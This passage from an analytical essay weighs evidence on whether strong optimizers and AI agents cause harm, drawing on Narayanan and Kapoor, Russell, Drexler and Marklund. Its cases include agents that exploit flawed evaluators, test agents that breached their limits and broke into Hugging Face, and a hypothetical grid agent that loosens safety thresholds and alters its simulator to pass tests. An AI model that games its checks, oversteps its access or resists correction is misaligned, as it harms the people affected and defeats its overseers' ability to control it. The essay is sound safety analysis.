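The first premise is true, but few cases have all three of its parts (strong optimization, an imperfect proxy and practical use). AlphaZero optimized very hard, but its objective was exact. The CoastRunners agent had a bad proxy but operated only inside a game. AlphaChip fits better, since it searched tens of thousands of layouts using a weak proxy and Google used some of them in manufactured chips. Even there, engineers chose the final layouts by other measures. Facebook's news feed fits all three parts, and it is also the case in which people most often allege serious harm.

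Whether the second premise holds depends partly on how easy the harm is to see. An overheated server room sets off an alarm. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly say that investigators can usually trace a transport crash to a faulty product. They say that tracing social harms to a recommendation algorithm is extremely hard, and that the research is still inconclusive.

The AI researcher Stuart Russell is more confident. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he writes that algorithms that maximize clicks will learn to manipulate people into clicking more predictably, and that this may be adding to polarization. The internal Facebook documents support a weaker claim, because they show that publishers and political parties adapted to the formula, not that the algorithm learned to change its users. The second premise therefore looks sound for chips and cooling plants but unsettled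 for news feeds.

### Which protections were necessary?

The table gives rough judgments of nine cases on the six features credited with safety. A case counts as having a downstream check only if something independent tests each result before it takes effect.

| Case | Stationary environment | Complete simulator | Hard constraints | Human override | Limited action space | Downstream check | Serious harm |
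|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (AlphaZero) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Yes | No | None |
| Chip layout (AlphaChip) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None known |
| Plasma (TCV) | Yes | Partly | Learned limits only | Too slow | Yes | No | None known |
| Balloons (Loon) | Partly | Partly | On commands | Yes | Yes | No | None known |
| Drone racing (Swift) | Partly | Partly | None reported | None reported | Yes | No | None known |
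| Cooling (BCOOLER) | No | No | On commands | Yes | Yes | Partly | None known |
| Ride matching (Lyft) | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | None known |
| News feed (Facebook) | No | No | None reported | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed |
| Agents in OpenAI's ExploitGym tests | No | No | Breached | Used late | No | No | Break-in at Hugging Face |

If a feature were necessary for harmlessness, every harmless case would have it. Cooling control lacked two of the four features that people usually credit, a stationary environment and a complete simulator. The plasma controller's only limits were learned, and it acted too fast for a person to override it usefully. Most of the harmless systems also acted without a downstream check.

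A limited action space is the only feature that all seven harmless cases share. Facebook's ranking program had one too, since it could only put posts in order, but a short list of actions gives little protection when each action affects millions of people who react to it. A limited action space may not be necessary either, since most runs by agents with broad access do no known harm.

The features can partly substitute for one another. In cooling, fixed limits and a fallback controller made up for the missing simulator, and in chip design, a slow but fairly accurate check made up for a crude proxy. But a substitute has to guard against the same harm and work fast enough. Handing control to a fallback controller protected BCOOLER's plant, but would have been too slow for the plasma at TCV.

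Low stakes can make up for the lack of nearly all six features. Swift had few protections, but a crash in its hangar risked little. For the same reason, its record is poor evidence of what would happen where a failure could hurt someone.

Engineers can give agents some of the missing features. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend "least privilege", a rule from computer security that gives each program access only to what its task requires. They also suggest making actions reversible and adding circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when a measurement passes a safety limit. US regulators introduced circuit breakers of this kind in financial markets after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part.

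These measures would restore a limited action space, hard constraints and a usable override. They would not make the internet stationary or simulate the people on it, but BCOOLER worked without a stationary environment or a simulator. Making the restored features as reliable as BCOOLER's would be harder, because BCOOLER could not attack the software that enforced its limits, whereas the agents in OpenAI's tests could. The third premise is therefore plausible for an agent that writes code for people to review, but much less plausible for one with a command line and an open internet connection.

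### Engineers chose favorable settings

Engineers mostly deployed these optimizers where mistakes would do little damage or be easy to catch, so the record may reflect their choices as much as how well optimization works. An invented example shows how large this selection effect could be. Suppose companies consider 100 uses for an optimizer, with a 1% chance of serious harm in 40 of them and a 30% chance in the other 60. If they go ahead with all 40 safer uses and only five of the others, they can expect serious harm in about 4% of their deployments, compared with about 18% if they had gone ahead with all 100. If half of the harmful cases among those 45 deployments also go unreported, the published rate will be about 2%.

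Real records are biased in more than one direction. Companies or their researchers wrote many of the accounts of success in closed settings, and they had little reason to publicize failures. The AI Incident Database collects failures, but from news reports, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that only some incidents become news. Neither kind of record includes the total number of deployments, so neither gives a failure rate.

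Narayanan and Kapoor see selection as a reason for optimism. They argue that organizations give a system important decisions only after it has done well on less important ones. If a robot told to get paperclips from a store as quickly as possible steals them, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before they trust it with anything serious. If organizations keep selecting systems this way, future deployments will be favorably selected too, and the past record will be a better guide to them than it first appears.

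Narayanan and Kapoor have some evidence that the filter exists. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They attribute much of this caution to safety. Self-driving cars improved through a cycle of driving, collecting data and driving in harder conditions, which somewhat resembles AlphaZero's self-play. AlphaZero took a few hours, but the cars took more than two decades because safety limited how much each round could expand on the last. Waymo, which was cautious, has outlasted Uber's self-driving unit and Cruise, which lost its license. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause this difference, though a handful of companies is a small sample.

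The filter sometimes fails. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors who had recognized the illness. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example to explain why organizations adopt complex models slowly, but it also shows that a flawed model can pass its tests and reach patients.

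A bigger difficulty is that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect the risks to come mainly from deploying AI, not from developing it. The filter depends on trying systems out where failure does little damage, and this test harmed an outside company. Better isolation might fix this, but developers can no longer assume that tests are low-stakes.

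### Safe settings or weak systems?

Nearly all the systems with good records were useless outside their own task. AlphaZero could not have written a persuasive email, and BCOOLER had no model of its operators. Their records therefore can't show how much of their safety came from the setting and how much from their own limitations.

Drexler argues that strong optimization tends to produce such limitations, just as a race car can't carry a busload of passengers. Abilities that an AI system doesn't need for its task use computing power, so a developer who optimizes the system for efficiency will tend to remove them. For this to reduce risk, the objective must be bounded in space, time and scope, and it must penalize resource use and side effects. BCOOLER met much of this description, since it controlled one plant and looked only 15 minutes ahead. If Drexler is right, engineers can deliberately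 keep a system weak outside its task, and the good record of narrow systems is a reason to build more of them.

Language models have made this less likely to happen by default. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, a follow-up to his report, Drexler writes that he had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, but a single language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. He still thinks developers can fit general models to narrow roles, and he knows of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents are more valuable. He concedes, however, that general agents may be easier to build than he had thought and that people will probably build them.

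A few cases help to separate the system's abilities from its setting:

| | Closed or tightly restricted setting | Open setting |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow system** | AlphaZero: no harm | Facebook's feed ranking: disputed harm |
| **General language model** | AlphaEvolve: exploited flawed evaluators, no known harm | ExploitGym agents: broke into Hugging Face |

AlphaEvolve is the most informative of the four cases for optimists. Its language models had broad knowledge, and the system exploited loopholes, but it could only submit programs for an evaluator to run. A restricted setting can therefore protect people even when the system inside it is not narrow. But four cases are far too few to measure how much each factor matters, and a more capable model might find a way to attack the computer running the evaluator.

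### The pessimistic argument

Pessimists can accept the good record of closed systems. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, says that building machines to optimize a fixed, known objective has been increasingly successful. He expects the approach to become untenable in real-world applications, because it is so difficult to specify objectives completely and correctly. Marklund and colleagues give a mathematical version of this concern. Together, their arguments run roughly as follows:

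1. In an open world, designers can't specify everything they care about, so the agent's objective is incomplete.
2. A sufficiently capable agent that pursues an incomplete objective will tend to produce results that score well and do great harm.
3. There are too many such results for designers to rule out each one in advance.
4. People will not be able to stop or correct the agent in time.
5. Therefore, capable agents with fixed objectives will tend to cause catastrophes unless developers limit their capabilities.

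Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on having few outages and on passing regular safety tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to prevent the shutdowns, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. Its score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. The danger here comes from the agent's skill, because a less competent agent would probably fail to get such changes accepted.

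### Learning human norms from text

Language models give a reason to doubt the first premise, because they learn a great deal from their training text about what people value. In 2019 Drexler proposed training models to predict human approval, and in a follow-up he says that language models now do this. An AI system that consulted such a model would learn that people don't want it to turn the world's resources into paperclips. Drexler also observes that most imagined AI disasters involve felonies, so consulting the law would help too.

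This reply weakens the assumption in Marklund and colleagues' main theorem that the values of different outcomes are unrelated. A model that has learned the patterns in people's preferences can estimate the value of situations its designers never considered, so designers may need to supply far less information than the theorem requires.

But a model can represent a norm accurately without acting on it, as METR's tests of o3 showed. The agent could also exploit predicted approval if developers used it as a reward, as with any other reward model. Marklund and colleagues say their results cover rewards learned from human feedback. Using an approval model as a check that can block the agent's actions would probably be safer than training the agent against it.

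### Do real agents maximize outcomes?

The second premise is easiest to defend for an ideal agent. Marklund and colleagues study what they call consequentialist objectives, which score only outcomes. They contrast these with objectives that score the actions themselves, as when developers train a system to imitate people. Current language models get some of both kinds of training, because they first learn to imitate text and are then trained with reinforcement learning.

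Developers also often stop reinforcement learning early and freeze the model's parameters before release. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a frozen model does not explicitly optimize a consequentialist objective when people use it, although some researchers worry that it may behave as if it did. They leave the question of when frozen models are safe to future work. Their theorems therefore give reason for caution about a direction of development, but they don't directly predict what today's agents will do.

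Narayanan and Kapoor expect that agents trained by reinforcement learning to pursue a single objective over a long period will be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended settings. The Hugging Face attack suggests that an agent can be both ineffective and dangerous, since the break-in did harm without improving the agents' scores. Those agents were built on language models with much broader training than the systems Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, so the incident is only an indirect test of their prediction.

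Russell also expects a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective to acquire resources and resist interference. Drexler replies that such behavior has no value for a goal with tight limits on time and resources. This reply is convincing for BCOOLER, but it gets weaker as developers give agents longer and less clearly bounded tasks.

### Patches and permissions

Marklund and colleagues agree that most known reward hacking did little harm and that designers could usually fix it, two points an optimist might raise against the third premise. But they are concerned about the failures that nobody has identified yet.

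The record so far doesn't show whether designers are working through a manageable list of flaws or fixing a few out of an enormous number. Either way, patching works only if someone notices the first failure and people can recover from it. Simulator bugs met those conditions, but a catastrophic blackout would not.

Closed systems differ most from the dangerous case on the fourth premise. *Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?*, a discussion of Russell's book *Human Compatible*, summarizes his concern as the combination of an incomplete objective and a system that people cannot easily reset. AlphaChip's objective was incomplete, but engineers could throw away any layout. Optimists therefore don't have to work out how to specify human values if they can keep agents easy to stop and the agents' actions easy to undo.

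Narrow permissions help with this, but they make agents less useful. If an agent that handles a company's email can only write drafts, a deceptive or mistaken message does no harm until a person sends it. But someone then has to read every draft, which uses up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if a person has to approve every action, either the reviewer approves actions without checking them or the company loses out to a less careful competitor. They prefer to combine restricted access, monitoring and periodic audits, with people stepping in only when necessary.

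Marklund and colleagues also say that limiting an agent's capabilities limits its value, although their Goldilocks' Law implies that some restricted optimization can still be worthwhile. They suggest letting an agent keep learning what people want, for example by asking about outcomes it is unsure of. Their theorems assume an objective fixed in advance, so they do not show how much this would help.

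### What each side would have to show

Conservative planning here means assuming that agents with broad access will eventually exploit flaws in their objectives, and restricting them until developers have good evidence that they won't. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative risk", meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, but research might settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

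They oppose restrictions that would give up substantial benefits because of such a risk, particularly limits on who may build powerful AI. But they support early warning systems, mandatory reporting of failures and protection for whistleblowers, which would help whether or not the pessimists are right. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about the restrictions.

To justify those measures, pessimists would first have to connect the theory to real models. Experiments could test whether frozen language models pursue high scores in unfamiliar settings by methods that nobody rewarded, as an outcome maximizer would. Researchers could also give successive models the same permissions and see whether the more capable ones do more damage. Finding new kinds of exploit at the same rate after years of patching would support the claim that the list of exploits is too long to finish. Pessimists would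 also need to show that cheaper protections, such as narrow permissions, either fail against capable agents or cost so much that companies abandon them.

They would not have to show that catastrophe is likely, since even a small chance of a very large loss can justify an expensive precaution. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can calculate that chance, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to derive it from. Forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. This objection makes it harder to justify a particular restriction by its expected benefits, but it doesn't show that the risk is low.

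To reject conservative planning, optimists would need failure rates for agents in open settings, collected by someone who did not choose only the favorable cases. The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a paper, co-written by Kapoor and Narayanan, proposing that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy. A single accuracy figure can hide important differences between two agents that each complete 95% of their tasks, such as whether they fail by giving up or by deleting files.

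Showing that serious failures are very rare would take an enormous number of runs. If n independent runs produce no serious incident, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below one in a million would therefore take around three million clean runs under realistic conditions. Agents that share a model or exchange messages are not fully independent, so the number needed would be higher. Developers would also have to start over whenever they released a substantially different model or gave an existing one broader access.
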